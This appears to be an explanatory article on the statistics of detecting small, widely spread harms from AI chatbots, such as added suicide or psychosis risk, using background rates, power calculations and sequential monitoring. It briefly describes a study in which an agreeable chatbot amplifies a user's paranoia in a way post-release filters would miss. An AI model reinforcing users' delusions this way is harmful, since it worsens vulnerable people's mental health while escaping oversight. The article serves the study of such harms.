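# When can AI harms spread thinly across many users be detected statistically?

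## Small added risks, large totals and the background rate

Thinly spread harm is a small added risk, or a small change for the worse, for each of very many people. Epidemiologists have long studied such harm from drinking water, diet and medicines, and the same reasoning applies to AI systems. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can injure many of them while each injury looks just like those that happen without it. Detecting the harm therefore requires comparing the number of cases among users with the number that would have occurred anyway. This is difficult largely because nobody can observe the second number directly.

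OpenAI put the weekly users of its chatbot, ChatGPT, at 1.2 billion in September 2026, according to a report by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). With that many users, a risk far too small to matter to any one of them can still add up to thousands of cases.

### Events and shifts

The harm may be a slightly higher chance of a discrete event, such as suicide or a psychotic episode, in which a person loses touch with reality through delusions or hallucinations. Almost all users are then unharmed, but a few are severely harmed.

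The harm may also be a slight shift in something everyone has to some degree, such as mood, the strength of a belief, or a skill. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) propose that beliefs could drift when a chatbot that tends to agree strengthens what the user already thinks, the user then expresses the stronger belief, and the chatbot adapts its next reply to it. They ran 300 simulated conversations of ten turns, in which one copy of the language model GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia and another copy played the chatbot. Paranoia on either side raised paranoia on the other. No humans took part, so the result shows how the model tends to behave but not whether people would respond the same way. Dohnány and colleagues also expect the filters that companies run after release to catch overt content but mostly miss this kind of gradual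 change.

A small shift leaves no obvious cases to count, but it does produce some, because clinicians draw a line somewhere on the scale. Suppose that scores for low mood follow a bell curve, and that a clinician diagnoses illness in anyone more than two standard deviations above the average (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread). About 2.28% of people lie beyond that line. Now move everybody up by 0.02 standard deviations, which no user would notice. The share beyond the line becomes

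1 − Φ(2 − 0.02) ≈ 2.39%,

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x. That is 4.8% more cases, or about 1.3 million people among 1.2 billion users. With the line at three standard deviations, the same shift gives nearly 7% more cases. Real scores do not follow a perfect bell curve and a real effect would not move everyone equally, so the figures are only an illustration. Still, a trivial change in the average can mean a visible change in the number of people at the extreme.

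### Counting what would have happened anyway

The *background rate* of an outcome is how often it would occur in the same people over the same period without the AI system. *‘Shift the narrative’ on suicide to prevent loss of 720,000 lives annually* (UN News, 2025) reports a World Health Organization (WHO) estimate of 8.9 suicides per 100,000 people worldwide in 2021, the latest year it covers. We round this to 9 for now.

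Rates of this kind run over *person-years*. One person observed for a year contributes one person-year, and so do twelve people observed for a month each. The unit suits a product that people take up and drop. A plain risk is harder to measure, since it requires following every member of a group for the whole period, as Rothman (2002) explains in *Measuring Disease Occurrence and Causal Effects*. If 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT in every week of a year, their use comes to 1.2 billion person-years, even if they are not the same people throughout. The expected number of suicides among them is then

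1,200,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 108,000 a year.

That is the figure with no effect of ChatGPT at all, and it works out at nearly 300 deaths a day.

Next, suppose that *exposure*, here the use of ChatGPT, raises the rate by 1%. The *relative risk*, which is the rate among the exposed divided by the background rate, is 1.01. The *excess cases* are those beyond what the background rate predicts:

108,000 × (1.01 − 1) = 1,080 a year.

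The 1% is illustrative, not an estimate. A single disaster that killed 1,080 people would be major news worldwide, but these deaths would be scattered over a year and across most countries, among 108,000 others that look the same. All of the dead would have been users, and some people in both the excess and the background group would have written to the chatbot about their distress. Without other evidence to distinguish the cases, the chance that a given death belongs to the excess is about one in a hundred.

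The number of excess cases is also a net figure. Dohnány and colleagues note that some users report that chatbots eased their suicidal thoughts. A system that caused 3,080 deaths and prevented 2,000 would raise the total by the same 1,080 as one that caused 1,080 and prevented none, and the count alone could not distinguish the two.

The same calculation for psychosis gives a rough idea of how many cases to expect by coincidence. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) pooled 44 estimates of how many adults aged 18 to 64 develop a psychotic disorder for the first time, and arrived at 26.6 new cases per 100,000 person-years (95% confidence interval 22.0 to 31.7). Among 1.2 billion users, that is about 319,000 first episodes a year, or 6,100 a week. Across the confidence interval alone, the weekly number ranges from 5,100 to 7,300.

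So even if ChatGPT has no effect on psychosis, several thousand people become psychotic for the first time each week soon after using it. OpenAI made a related point in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), saying that distress exists in every society and that a growing user base brings some of it into the conversations. A journalist who documents twenty such cases in a month has found fewer than one in a thousand of those expected by coincidence. This is not evidence that the chatbot is harmless. If it doubled the rate of psychosis, there would be another 6,100 cases a week, and the journalist could still have the same twenty stories. Dohnány and colleagues, two of whom have seen similar cases in their UK clinics, likewise say that causality is difficult to infer from anecdotal reports.

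### Which background rate?

The background rate is defined as the rate in the same people without the AI system. Any published rate is a substitute, measured in other people and usually in other years. The table applies several rates from Jongsma and colleagues as if they held for all 1.2 billion users.

| Rate used | New cases per 100,000 person-years | Expected cases a week among 1.2 billion users |
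|---|---|---|
| All psychotic disorders, pooled | 26.6 | 6,100 |
| Lowest single estimate (Santiago, Spain) | 6.3 | 1,400 |
| Highest single estimate (United States) | 90.0 | 20,700 |
| Ages 18–24, one multinational study | 44.2 | 10,200 |
| Ages 60–64, same study | 5.5 | 1,300 |
| Non-affective psychosis, first-contact studies | 17.4 | 4,000 |
| Non-affective psychosis, population registers | 90.9 | 20,900 |

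The last two rows cover the same group of illnesses, schizophrenia and related disorders in which disturbed mood is not the main feature, but they use different counting methods. First-contact studies count people when they first reach a relevant service, while population registers cover an entire health system. The register figure is five times as high, and it exceeds the pooled figure for all psychotic disorders, a broader category. An investigator who collected ChatGPT cases from broad health records and compared them with a first-contact rate could find a fivefold increase that came entirely from the difference in counting methods.

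Most of the studies in the review also took place in Europe (140 of 177), and 11 took place in Asia, so applying a pooled rate to much of ChatGPT's user base is an extrapolation.

The expected number of cases also depends on the time window. The 6,100 cases are first episodes within seven days of a week in which the person used ChatGPT. Over the 30 days following a given week, the expected number among that week's users is about 26,000. Either window is valid, but cases have to be collected over the same window used to calculate the expected number, and informal collections often have no stated window.

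Suicide statistics are far too imprecise for an effect of 1%, even though they look firmer because there is one well-known global figure. Rounding that figure from 8.9 to 9 per 100,000 people adds 1,200 expected deaths, more than the 1,080 in the example. The 8.9 is also an age-standardised rate, according to the International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP) notice *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025), which means it has been reweighted to a standard mix of ages so that old and young countries compare fairly. Dividing WHO's 727,000 deaths by the 7.9 billion people alive in 2021 gives about 9.2 instead, which raises the expected number of deaths among users to around 110,000.

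The expected number of deaths also depends on where users live. WHO's regional suicide rates run from 4.0 per 100,000 in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.5 in Africa, so the expected total would be 48,000 if all users lived in the first region and 138,000 if they all lived in the second. Rates in single countries range from under 1 to over 30, as The Star (2025), a Kenyan newspaper, reported from the same WHO estimates. It also reported that more than twice as many men as women die by suicide. If the ratio were exactly two, an increase in men's share of users from 50% to 55% would raise expected deaths by 3.3%, with no change in the chatbot's effect on anyone.

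The ages of users can make their background suicide rate higher or lower than the world's. Small children hardly ever die by suicide or use a chatbot, so leaving them out of the world's population raises the rate that applies to users. If older people are scarce among users, that lowers the rate, because 44% of suicides happen at age 50 or later, according to WHO's *Suicide worldwide in 2021*, and only about a quarter of the world's people are that old. For psychosis, a young user base clearly raises the expected number, as the age rows of the table show.

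The background rate also changes over time. The global suicide rate has fallen by 35% since 2000, or about 2% a year on average, so a 1% effect would be about half the size of one year's ordinary decline. The latest WHO figures are for 2021, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they cannot include its effect. But anyone who uses them for 2026 has to guess the trend since 2021.

The underlying counts also contain errors. According to WHO's *Suicide data*, 86 of the 183 member states with estimates for 2021 had death registration data good enough to use directly. WHO modelled the rates in the other 97, where about 61% of the world's suicides occur. Officials often record suicides as accidents or deaths of undetermined intent, and WHO thinks such errors probably affect suicide more than most other causes of death.

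The number of users also changes. OpenAI announced more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to DoNews' Chinese news item *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. At 900 million, the expected number of suicides is 81,000 a year, which is 27,000 fewer than at 1.2 billion. From February to September, user growth alone would have raised the expected annualized number of suicides among users by a third.

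Even after adjusting for age, sex and country, chatbot users may differ from the general population in their background rate of mental illness. Dohnány and colleagues expect isolated and lonely people to use chatbots more often and for longer, and such people may already have a higher rate of mental illness. However, people too ill to use a computer are missing from the user base, which lowers the rate among users. The right background rate for heavy users could therefore be well above or below the general one, and national tables don't provide it.

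At this scale, uncertainty about the background rate is a bigger problem than chance, because it is many times larger than a 1% effect. A yearly count of about 108,000 independent deaths would typically vary by about 330 through chance, well under the 1,080 deaths that a 1% effect would add. Someone who knew the true background rate exactly and could count every death among users would therefore be able to detect the effect.

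### Harms with and without a signature

The same excess is much easier to detect when the background rate is close to zero. If a condition strikes one person in a hundred million each year, we would expect 12 cases annually among 1.2 billion users. Adding the same 1,080 excess cases as before brings the total to 1,092, a relative risk of 91, compared with 1.01 for the same number of excess suicides. Doctors could notice this without the worldwide total. A city with a million users would expect one case in a century, so a second case within a few months would lead local doctors to ask what the patients had in common. The conclusion would hold even if the estimated background rate were wrong by a factor of three.

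Drug safety specialists have terms for this difference. *Safety Monitoring of Medicinal Products* (2000), the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's guide for new national centres that collect reports of side effects, sorts harmful effects into types A, B and C. Type A effects result from what the drug does in the body. They are fairly common, increase with the dose, and can usually be reproduced by researchers, often before the drug goes on sale. Type B effects occur rarely and unpredictably in a predisposed minority, such as bone marrow failure after taking the antibiotic chloramphenicol.

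The relevant class here is type C, in which use of a drug raises the frequency of a disease that also occurs spontaneously. These effects often take a long time to appear, and the time between taking the drug and falling ill often doesn't suggest a link. They can be serious and common, and can have a large effect on public health. The painkiller rofecoxib, which raised the rate of heart attacks, fits this description, as would a chatbot that slightly raised the rate of psychosis or suicide.

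According to the guide, individual reports from doctors work well for reactions that are specific or that come soon after the drug, such as anaphylactic shock (a sudden, severe allergic reaction). They work less well for illnesses like cancer, and they are a poor way to learn how frequent any reaction is. A doctor who sees a patient with a common illness knows several ordinary causes for it and has no particular reason to report it.

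Some patients have delusions about the chatbot itself, which is suggestive but limited evidence that the chatbot caused their psychosis. A person who was going to become psychotic anyway, and who talks to a chatbot every day, could easily build a delusion around it. The content of the delusion shows that the chatbot was part of the patient's life, but not whether the patient would have stayed well without it. Answering that still requires comparing rates of psychosis.

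### Small risks to many people

Harms spread thinly across many users can still add up to a large total. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made the classic argument for this in his lecture *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985), where he pointed out that a large number of people at small risk may produce more cases than a small number at high risk. His example was Down's syndrome. Mothers under 30 each have a very low chance of bearing a child with the condition, but there are so many of them that they had half of the affected births. Mothers of 40 and over, at much higher individual risk, had 13%.

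With the suicide figures, doubling the risk for 6 million users who start from the ordinary background rate adds 540 deaths, half as many as a 1% rise in risk for all 1.2 billion users. Rose's "may" is important, though, because if the background rate among those 6 million is ten times the ordinary one, the doubling adds 5,400 deaths, five times as many as the 1% rise. Which effect is larger for a given AI system depends on facts about its users. Rose's argument shows only that a small risk per person is no reason to dismiss the diluted effect.

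Rose also concluded that if everyone in a population has the same exposure, comparing the sick with the healthy inside that population will not reveal the exposure as a cause. It will only identify the people who are most susceptible to it. His example was the possible harm from soft drinking water. Everyone's water in Scotland is soft, so comparing Scottish patients with healthy Scots would have been futile, and the association emerged only when researchers included regions with a wider range of water hardness.

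ChatGPT's weekly users make up about one in seven of the world's people, so the world is still far from that situation, but one age group in one country could be much closer to it. If nearly every student at a university uses a chatbot, a comparison of students who became ill with students who stayed well would tend to identify loneliness, poor sleep or a family history of illness as risk factors. The chatbot would not stand out, because both groups used it.

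## How large an effect must be to stand out

Suppose an investigator finds a comparison group of people who don't use the chatbot but have the same background rate as users. (Such groups are hard to find because users and non-users differ in other ways, a problem called confounding.) The two groups will still rarely have the same number of cases, because both counts vary by chance. An added risk stands out only if it is large relative to that variation.

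A difference is *statistically significant* at the 5% level if chance alone would have less than a 5% probability of producing one at least that large. *Statistical power* is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if it exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest effect a study would detect with that power.

### Comparing two groups

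Let p0 be the share of the comparison group that has the outcome, p1 the share among the exposed, and n the number of people in each group. Over many repetitions of the study, the observed difference between the two shares would scatter around the true difference with a standard error of

√( [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / n ).

A difference is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed one would fall short about half the time, so the power would be 50%. Reaching 80% requires another 0.84 standard errors, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. The true difference therefore has to be 2.80 standard errors. Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

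n per group = 7.85 × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p1 − p0)²,

where 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, calculated before rounding. For 90% power the number would be 10.5.

If the outcome is rare, 1 − p0 and 1 − p1 are both close to 1, and p1 is p0 times the relative risk (RR). The formula then simplifies to a number of events:

background events per group = 7.85 × (1 + RR) / (RR − 1)².

Background cases are those that each group would have without the AI system. The required number of cases is the same for any rare outcome, and the background rate only determines how many people are needed to observe that number.

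| Relative risk | Background events per group | Person-years per group at 10 events per 100,000 a year | People per group if the outcome affects 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 240,000 | 200 |
| 1.5 | 79 | 790,000 | 680 |
| 1.1 | 1,650 | 16 million | 15,000 |
| 1.05 | 6,400 | 64 million | 58,000 |
| 1.01 | 158,000 | 1.6 billion | 1.4 million |

(The bell curve is a crude approximation for counts as low as 24, so the top row is rough.)

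Detecting an effect one-tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many events, because excess cases grow in proportion to the size of the study, while chance variation grows only with its square root. Solving the formula for the effect shows that, for small risks, the minimum detectable effect is about 4 divided by the square root of the number of background events per group. With 10,000 background events in each group, that is 4%.

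Large relative risks are easy to detect by this standard. Jongsma and colleagues reported a pooled rate of 26.6 first episodes of psychosis per 100,000 person-years. At that rate, detecting a doubling among users would require following about 89,000 users and as many comparable non-users for a year. A single large health system could have that many patients, so even a modest study could detect a doubling if it had a good comparison group.

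At the other extreme, detecting a 1% rise in suicide would require 1.6 billion person-years of data on users (last row) and an equally large group of comparable non-users. All 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT would take about 16 months to supply the user data. A very large comparison group, or exact knowledge of the background rate, would roughly halve the number of suicides needed among users to 78,500, which is fewer than the 108,000 expected among ChatGPT's users each year.

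### Common outcomes and continuous scores

Detecting an effect on a common outcome takes far fewer people, as the last column of the table shows. A relative risk of 1.01, for example, takes about a thousandth as many person-years to detect for an outcome that affects 10% of people as for one that affects 10 in 100,000.

Researchers can therefore use a smaller sample if they study a common precursor instead of the rare event. In the United States, 48,824 people died by suicide in 2024, while an estimated 14.3 million adults, roughly one in eighteen, seriously thought about it and 2.2 million attempted it, according to CDC's *Suicide Data and Statistics*. Detecting a 5% relative increase in the share of adults with suicidal thoughts would take about 110,000 people per group, compared with about 46 million person-years per group for the same relative increase in deaths. The conclusion is weaker,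 however, because it depends on people in both groups reporting their thoughts truthfully and in the same way, and even a real rise in suicidal thoughts need not produce a proportional rise in deaths.

For a trait that everyone has to some degree, the investigator can compare average scores. If d is the shift in standard deviations, the difference between two group averages has a standard error of √(2/n), also in standard deviations. Setting d equal to 2.80 of these gives

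n per group = 15.7 / d².

Detecting the shift in the earlier example, where everyone's mood score moved by 0.02 standard deviations, requires about 39,000 people per group. The shift also pushed 4.8% more people past the threshold for a diagnosis. An investigator who counted only diagnoses would need about 290,000 people per group to detect it, because a diagnosis records only which side of the threshold a person's score is on.

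The advantage shrinks if the questionnaire is unreliable. If half of the variation in scores were measurement error, the same change in mood would be a smaller fraction of the total spread, and the required number would double to about 78,000. A company with hundreds of millions of users could still reach that number, though it would have to persuade many of them to answer questions about their mood. The test can't show whether a shift of 0.02 matters.

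### What a national count can show

National death counts are free and cover almost everybody. The United States has about 49,000 suicides a year. If deaths occur independently, a count of that size has a standard deviation of about its square root, 221. Multiplying by 2.80 gives 620 deaths, so an investigator who knew the expected number exactly would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 1.3%. If the investigator uses the previous year's count as the expected number, the minimum detectable rise becomes 1.8%, because that count also varies by chance.

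The count also changes for reasons other than chance. *Changes in Suicide Rates in the United States From 2022 to 2023* (Garnett and Zehner, 2025) provides the figures below through 2023, and *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) provides the one for 2024. The last column shows each change divided by the standard error expected from chance alone.

| Year | US suicides | Change from the year before | Change in standard errors |
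|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 42,826 | | |
| 2015 | 44,193 | +3.2% | 4.6 |
| 2016 | 44,965 | +1.7% | 2.6 |
| 2017 | 47,173 | +4.9% | 7.3 |
| 2018 | 48,344 | +2.5% | 3.8 |
| 2019 | 47,511 | −1.7% | −2.7 |
| 2020 | 45,979 | −3.2% | −5.0 |
| 2021 | 48,183 | +4.8% | 7.2 |
| 2022 | 49,476 | +2.7% | 4.1 |
| 2023 | 49,316 | −0.3% | −0.5 |
| 2024 | 48,824 | −1.0% | −1.6 |

Chance alone would produce a change larger than 1.96 standard errors in about one year out of twenty, but eight of these ten changes are that large. Population growth explains only part of this, since the age-adjusted rate also rose by about 4% in 2017 and again in 2021. Both increases came before ChatGPT's release, yet a test that allowed only for chance would have flagged both as large effects of ChatGPT.

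The ten yearly changes have a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points, where chance alone would give 0.65. If we use 2.8 points as the standard error, one year's change would have to differ from the usual change by 2.80 × 2.8, or about 7.8 percentage points (about 3,800 deaths), to stand out with 80% power. Ten changes, some of them from the pandemic years, give only a rough estimate of the variation, and a good statistical model of its causes could remove some of it. But the limit for a simple year-to-year comparison is clearly several times the 1.3% suggested by chance alone.

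The number of American suicides fell slightly in 2023 and 2024, ChatGPT's first two full years. This is some evidence against a very large effect, but almost no evidence either way about an effect of 1% or 2%, which an unrelated decline could easily have hidden.

Collecting more deaths doesn't solve the problem. If B is the number of deaths in each of two years and s is the standard deviation of the real change between years, the minimum detectable effect is approximately

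2.80 × √(2/B + s²).

Only the first term under the root shrinks as the number of deaths grows. A country with a hundred times as many suicides and the same yearly swings (s = 2.7%) would have a minimum detectable effect of 7.6% instead of 7.8%. Pooling several countries would help more, if their suicide rates don't all rise and fall together. Comparing users with non-users within the same year would also help, because a recession or a pandemic affects both groups, though perhaps not equally.

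Bias, a systematic error in one direction, doesn't shrink with more data. If users' background rate were 2% higher than the comparison group's, a study of a harmless chatbot would converge on a relative risk of 1.02. With about 40,000 background events per group, the study would have an 80% chance of finding that difference statistically significant. A larger study would narrow the confidence interval around 1.02, even though the true relative risk is 1.

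### Which years to compare with

The expected number also depends on which years the investigator projects it from. Garnett and Curtin (2024), in *Suicide Mortality in the United States, 2002–2022*, found a statistically significant fall in the US rate from 2018 to 2020 and a statistically significant rise from then to 2022. A year later, with data for 2003 to 2023, Garnett and Zehner found no significant trend from 2018 to 2023, although the rates for the years in both briefs were the same. They warn that their trends may differ from those in earlier reports that cover different years. HealthDay's *Age-Adjusted Suicide Rate Increased From 2014 to 2017 and Then Plateaued* (2026) reports that the next brief in the series moved the turning point to 2017, with a rise before it and no significant change from then to 2024.

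The choice of baseline can reverse the result for someone investigating whether chatbots made suicides unusually high in 2023. Continuing the growth of 2020 to 2022 gives about 51,300 expected deaths, roughly 2,000 more than the actual 49,316. If the investigator uses the average for 2018 to 2022 instead, the expected number is about 47,900, and the actual count is about 1,400 too high. Both gaps are several times what chance would produce, but neither is a good estimate of ChatGPT's effect. The investigator should at least choose the baseline before seeing the 2023 count.

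### Dilution by people who were not exposed

National figures mix users with everyone else. If f is the share of background cases that occur among the exposed, the relative risk in the whole population is

1 + f × (RR − 1).

If 20% of the population uses a chatbot that raises its users' risk by 5%, and users have the same background rate as other people, the population's rate rises by only 1%. The number of events required per group then rises from 6,400 to 158,000. This number grows with the inverse square of the exposed share, so cutting the share to a fifth multiplies the required events by about 25. With 10% exposed, the number is about 630,000.

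When only some of the population uses a chatbot, its effect on users must be much larger to stand out in the US count. If a fifth of the background suicides occurred among users, their risk would have to rise by about 39% to raise the national total by 7.8%. A chatbot could then raise every user's risk by a quarter without the change standing out from ordinary yearly variation.

A study needs far fewer cases if it records who was exposed. Suppose again that a fifth of background cases occur among users and that the true relative risk is 1.05. A study that sorted cases and the population into users and non-users would need about 20,000 background cases in total. Comparing the whole population with a similar one that had no chatbot would require 158,000 in each population. The United States has 20,000 suicides in about five months, but death certificates don't record whether the person used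 a chatbot.

Exposure can also be diluted over time. Suppose everyone uses a faulty version of a model that is in service for one week, and the expected number of deaths is known exactly. The 1.3% limit on the annual US count would then correspond to a 66% rise in that week's deaths, because a week is only one fifty-second of the year. If the investigator examines that week alone, with about 940 expected deaths, the minimum detectable effect is 9%. The weekly count varies more by chance relative to its size, but the effect in it is undiluted. The investigator needs to know when the model changed, and the harm has to follow quickly. Extra cases of an illness that takes months to develop wouldn't fall in the same week.

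The same arithmetic applies if only some users are susceptible. An average over all users dilutes an effect on a small group of them.

### Many outcomes

So far the investigator has tested one outcome once. A real monitoring programme would probably follow several illnesses in many countries, age groups and model versions. Suppose it makes 1,000 comparisons, and the AI system has a real effect in ten of them. With 80% power, it would find about eight of the ten. At the 5% level, it would also flag about 50 of the other 990. About 86% of the comparisons it flagged would be false alarms.

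The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Each of the 1,000 tests must then reach a significance level of 0.005%, or 4.06 standard errors instead of 1.96. The 7.85 in the sample-size formula becomes (4.06 + 0.84)², or about 24, so each test needs roughly three times as many events. For a relative risk of 1.05, that is nearly 20,000 background events per group.

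The required sample grows slowly after that. A million comparisons would need about five times the sample of a single test. Tripling the sample is inconvenient when a single test needs 79 events, but probably infeasible when it needs 158,000.

Garnett and Zehner compared suicide rates in 2022 and 2023 across the 50 states and the District of Columbia, and found significant changes in five states. Fifty-one tests at the 5% level would produce two or three such changes by chance even if no underlying rate had moved. A rough recalculation from the published counts and rates puts the clearest change, a 16% fall in Iowa, at 2.9 standard errors. A Bonferroni correction for 51 tests raises the threshold to 3.3 standard errors, so none of the five would pass. Delaware's 12% rise was not significant even at the uncorrected 5% level, because the state had only 130 suicides in 2022 and 144 in 2023.

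The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm, which may be stricter than a monitoring programme needs. A programme can instead control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false, and accept that investigators will follow up some false alarms. In *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*, Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026) describe databases of side-effect reports that cover thousands of drugs and thousands of events, so there are millions of possible drug-event pairs to compare. They note that two of the standard measures treat each pair separately, which can inflate the false discovery rate, and that other researchers have proposed corrected versions.

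*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) likewise recommends controlling the false discovery rate when many monitors run at once on medical AI. It cites a finding that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. The paper covers only models that predict outcomes such as diagnoses, and explicitly excludes large language models. The statistical argument also applies to chatbots, but they have many more possible outcomes, and no one has a complete list of them.

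A monitoring programme can also choose a few outcomes in advance, so that correcting for multiple tests raises the detection threshold less. It may then miss a harm that affects only other outcomes. Combining many outcomes into a single index avoids the correction, but if the AI system affects only one of them, the others dilute the effect.

### Repeated looks

People who monitor for harm want to detect it early, so they test the data again as new cases arrive. If they use the ordinary 5% threshold each time, the chance of at least one false alarm about a harmless product rises to about 14% after five equally spaced tests and 32% after fifty, which is about a year of weekly testing. The chance rises more slowly than it would with fifty separate studies because each test reuses the earlier data.

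*Sequential* methods fix this by spreading the permitted error over all the planned looks at the data. Vaccine safety researchers in the United States adopted them because they wanted to test their data every week, according to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*. The maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, is now commonly used in this field. The statistician Martin Kulldorff and colleagues developed it for vaccine monitoring.

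*Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* sets out the steps. Before monitoring starts, the investigator computes a critical value from the chosen error rate, the number of looks and the amount of data expected at each. At every look, the investigator finds the relative risk that best fits all the data so far and calculates how much better it fits than no effect. The first time this quantity exceeds the critical value, the method gives a signal. For a simple count of c cases against an expected number μ, the quantity is the log likelihood ratio

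LLR = c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ),

and the investigator sets it to zero if c is no larger than μ, since only an increase counts.

If 130 cases occur where 100 were expected, the log-likelihood ratio (LLR) is 130 × ln(1.3) − 30, or about 4.1. A single planned test for an increase at the 5% level requires an LLR of about 1.35. A Bonferroni correction that treats 52 weekly looks as separate tests requires about 4.8. The MaxSPRT critical value for 52 looks lies between these two thresholds, because successive looks share most of their data.

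Sequential testing is good at catching large effects early. Suppose the critical value is 4 and cases arrive at exactly the raised rate. With a relative risk of 2, the LLR reaches 4 after about 10 expected cases. With a relative risk of 1.05 it takes about 3,300 expected cases, and with 1.01 about 80,000. It would take roughly nine months to reach 80,000 expected suicides among ChatGPT's users. But if the investigator had set the expected number 1% too low, a harmless chatbot would trigger the same signal after about the same time.

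MaxSPRT gave encouraging results for larger risks in a test on real data. According to the review *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, Brown and colleagues applied it to six years of records from about eight million members of US health plans. They looked for well-documented side effects of five drugs, including rofecoxib, and found four of the five. Two drugs chosen as negative controls because they should show no effect gave no signal. Because all five risks were already known, the test doesn't show how well MaxSPRT would detect an effect too small for anyone to have found before.

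*Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* also describes a less successful trial, in which the developers compared two types of vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough), an older one made from whole bacterial cells and a newer acellular one. Earlier studies had led them to expect more seizures after the older type, but the data appeared to show fewer. The crude figures from each site showed strong trends in recorded seizure rates over time, most likely because the sites had become better at collecting data. Correcting for repeated looks at the data does not remove this kind of error, so *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error* combines MaxSPRT with a separate correction for bias.

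South Korea also used background rates to monitor COVID-19 vaccines. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* describes monthly tests that compared the rate of each outcome in a set period after vaccination with its background rate. When an outcome crossed the threshold, the researchers ran further analyses to check whether the signal persisted under other assumptions. Such a comparison is harder for chatbots because a person may use one every day for years, which leaves no single date from which to measure a period of risk, as there is with a vaccination.

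Most sequential methods also assume that data from earlier looks don't change. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* calls this the "anchoring assumption", and US death records violate it. In data received by 10 May 2026, Ahmad and colleagues counted 48,789 suicides in 2025, 35 fewer than in 2024. By September, KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026) put the 2025 count nearly 250 above the 2024 count. The revision was about 0.6% of the total, more than half the increase that a 1% effect would produce. Waiting for final figures avoids the problem, but they usually come out about 11 months after the year ends.

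### Reading a result of "no significant effect"

Studies of small risks will often find no significant effect, whether or not one exists. Suppose a study of suicide is large enough to expect 1,000 background suicides in each group. At a rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, that requires ten million person-years per group, which is huge by ordinary standards. Yet if the true relative risk were 1.05, the study would have only about a 20% chance of detecting the increase.

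If the study found exactly the same rate in both groups, the 95% confidence interval (the range of relative risks reasonably compatible with the data) would run from about 0.92 to 1.09. With 108,000 suicides expected each year among ChatGPT's users, the upper end would mean about 9,900 extra deaths a year and the lower end about 9,100 fewer. A headline that the study "found no link" would be accurate, but the result would fall far short of showing that the chatbot was safe.

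If the true relative risk were 1.05, a significant result from the same study would also be misleading. The observed relative risk would have to be at least about 1.09 to reach significance, so every significant result in the harmful direction would overstate the added risk by about 80% or more. For this reason, the first published estimate of a thinly spread harm could easily be too high, and a larger study that found a smaller effect wouldn't necessarily contradict it.

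The width of the interval matters for positive findings as well. Tan and colleagues give the example of two drug-event pairs, each with an estimated 1.5 times as many reports as expected. The interval for this ratio runs from 1.05 to 4.95 for one pair and from 1.45 to 1.65 for the other. Both would look the same on a list of signals, although the first is compatible with anything from a slight increase to almost five times the expected number of reports.

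In Dolin and colleagues' test for a decline in a model's performance, whoever runs the test first sets the largest acceptable decline, and the test checks whether the actual decline exceeds it. A company or regulator could do the same for harm to users by setting a maximum tolerable relative risk. A null result would then be reassuring only if the whole confidence interval lay below that maximum. With a maximum of 1.05, the study with 1,000 events per group would not be reassuring even though it found no difference, because its confidence interval extends above 1.05.

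## When the harm falls on a small group of users

A study whose whole confidence interval lies below a relative risk of 1.05 is reassuring about the average user, but it does not rule out a much larger risk for a few. Suppose a chatbot triples the risk for 1% of its users and leaves everyone else's unchanged, and that both groups have the same background rate. The average relative risk is then

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.02.

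Detecting this among all users takes about 40,000 background events per group. Inside the affected 1%, where the relative risk is 3, it takes about 8. At 10 events per 100,000 a year, that is about 400 million person-years per group against about 80,000. (The formula is rough at such low counts, and an exact test would need nine or ten events for the same power.)

The larger study has plenty of data on the affected users. They account for 4 million of its 400 million person-years and about 1,200 cases, 400 of which would have occurred anyway. The 800 extra cases amount to 20 standard errors when these users are analyzed separately, but only 2.8 when all users are analyzed together, because the other 99% add chance variation but no extra cases.

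A 2% rise in everyone's risk would produce the same total. Either pattern would add 2,160 suicides a year among ChatGPT's users. But if the harm is concentrated, the company could prevent it by changing how the model treats 12 million people, provided it knew who they were.

Assuming equal background rates is a simplification. If the susceptible 1% had five times the background rate of other users, tripling their risk would raise the average relative risk to about 1.10, and about 1,800 background events per group would be enough to detect the increase.

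When the affected group is even smaller, the average across all users becomes useless. OpenAI found signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in about 0.15% of weekly users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). That is 1.8 million of 1.2 billion users. If these people had an ordinary background suicide rate and the chatbot tripled it, the average relative risk across all users would be 1.003. Detecting that increase would take about 1.7 million background suicides in each comparison group, or 16 years of data on all of ChatGPT's users. Detecting the tripling among the 1.8 million alone would take eight background suicides, which they would reach in under three weeks.

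### Which users are most affected?

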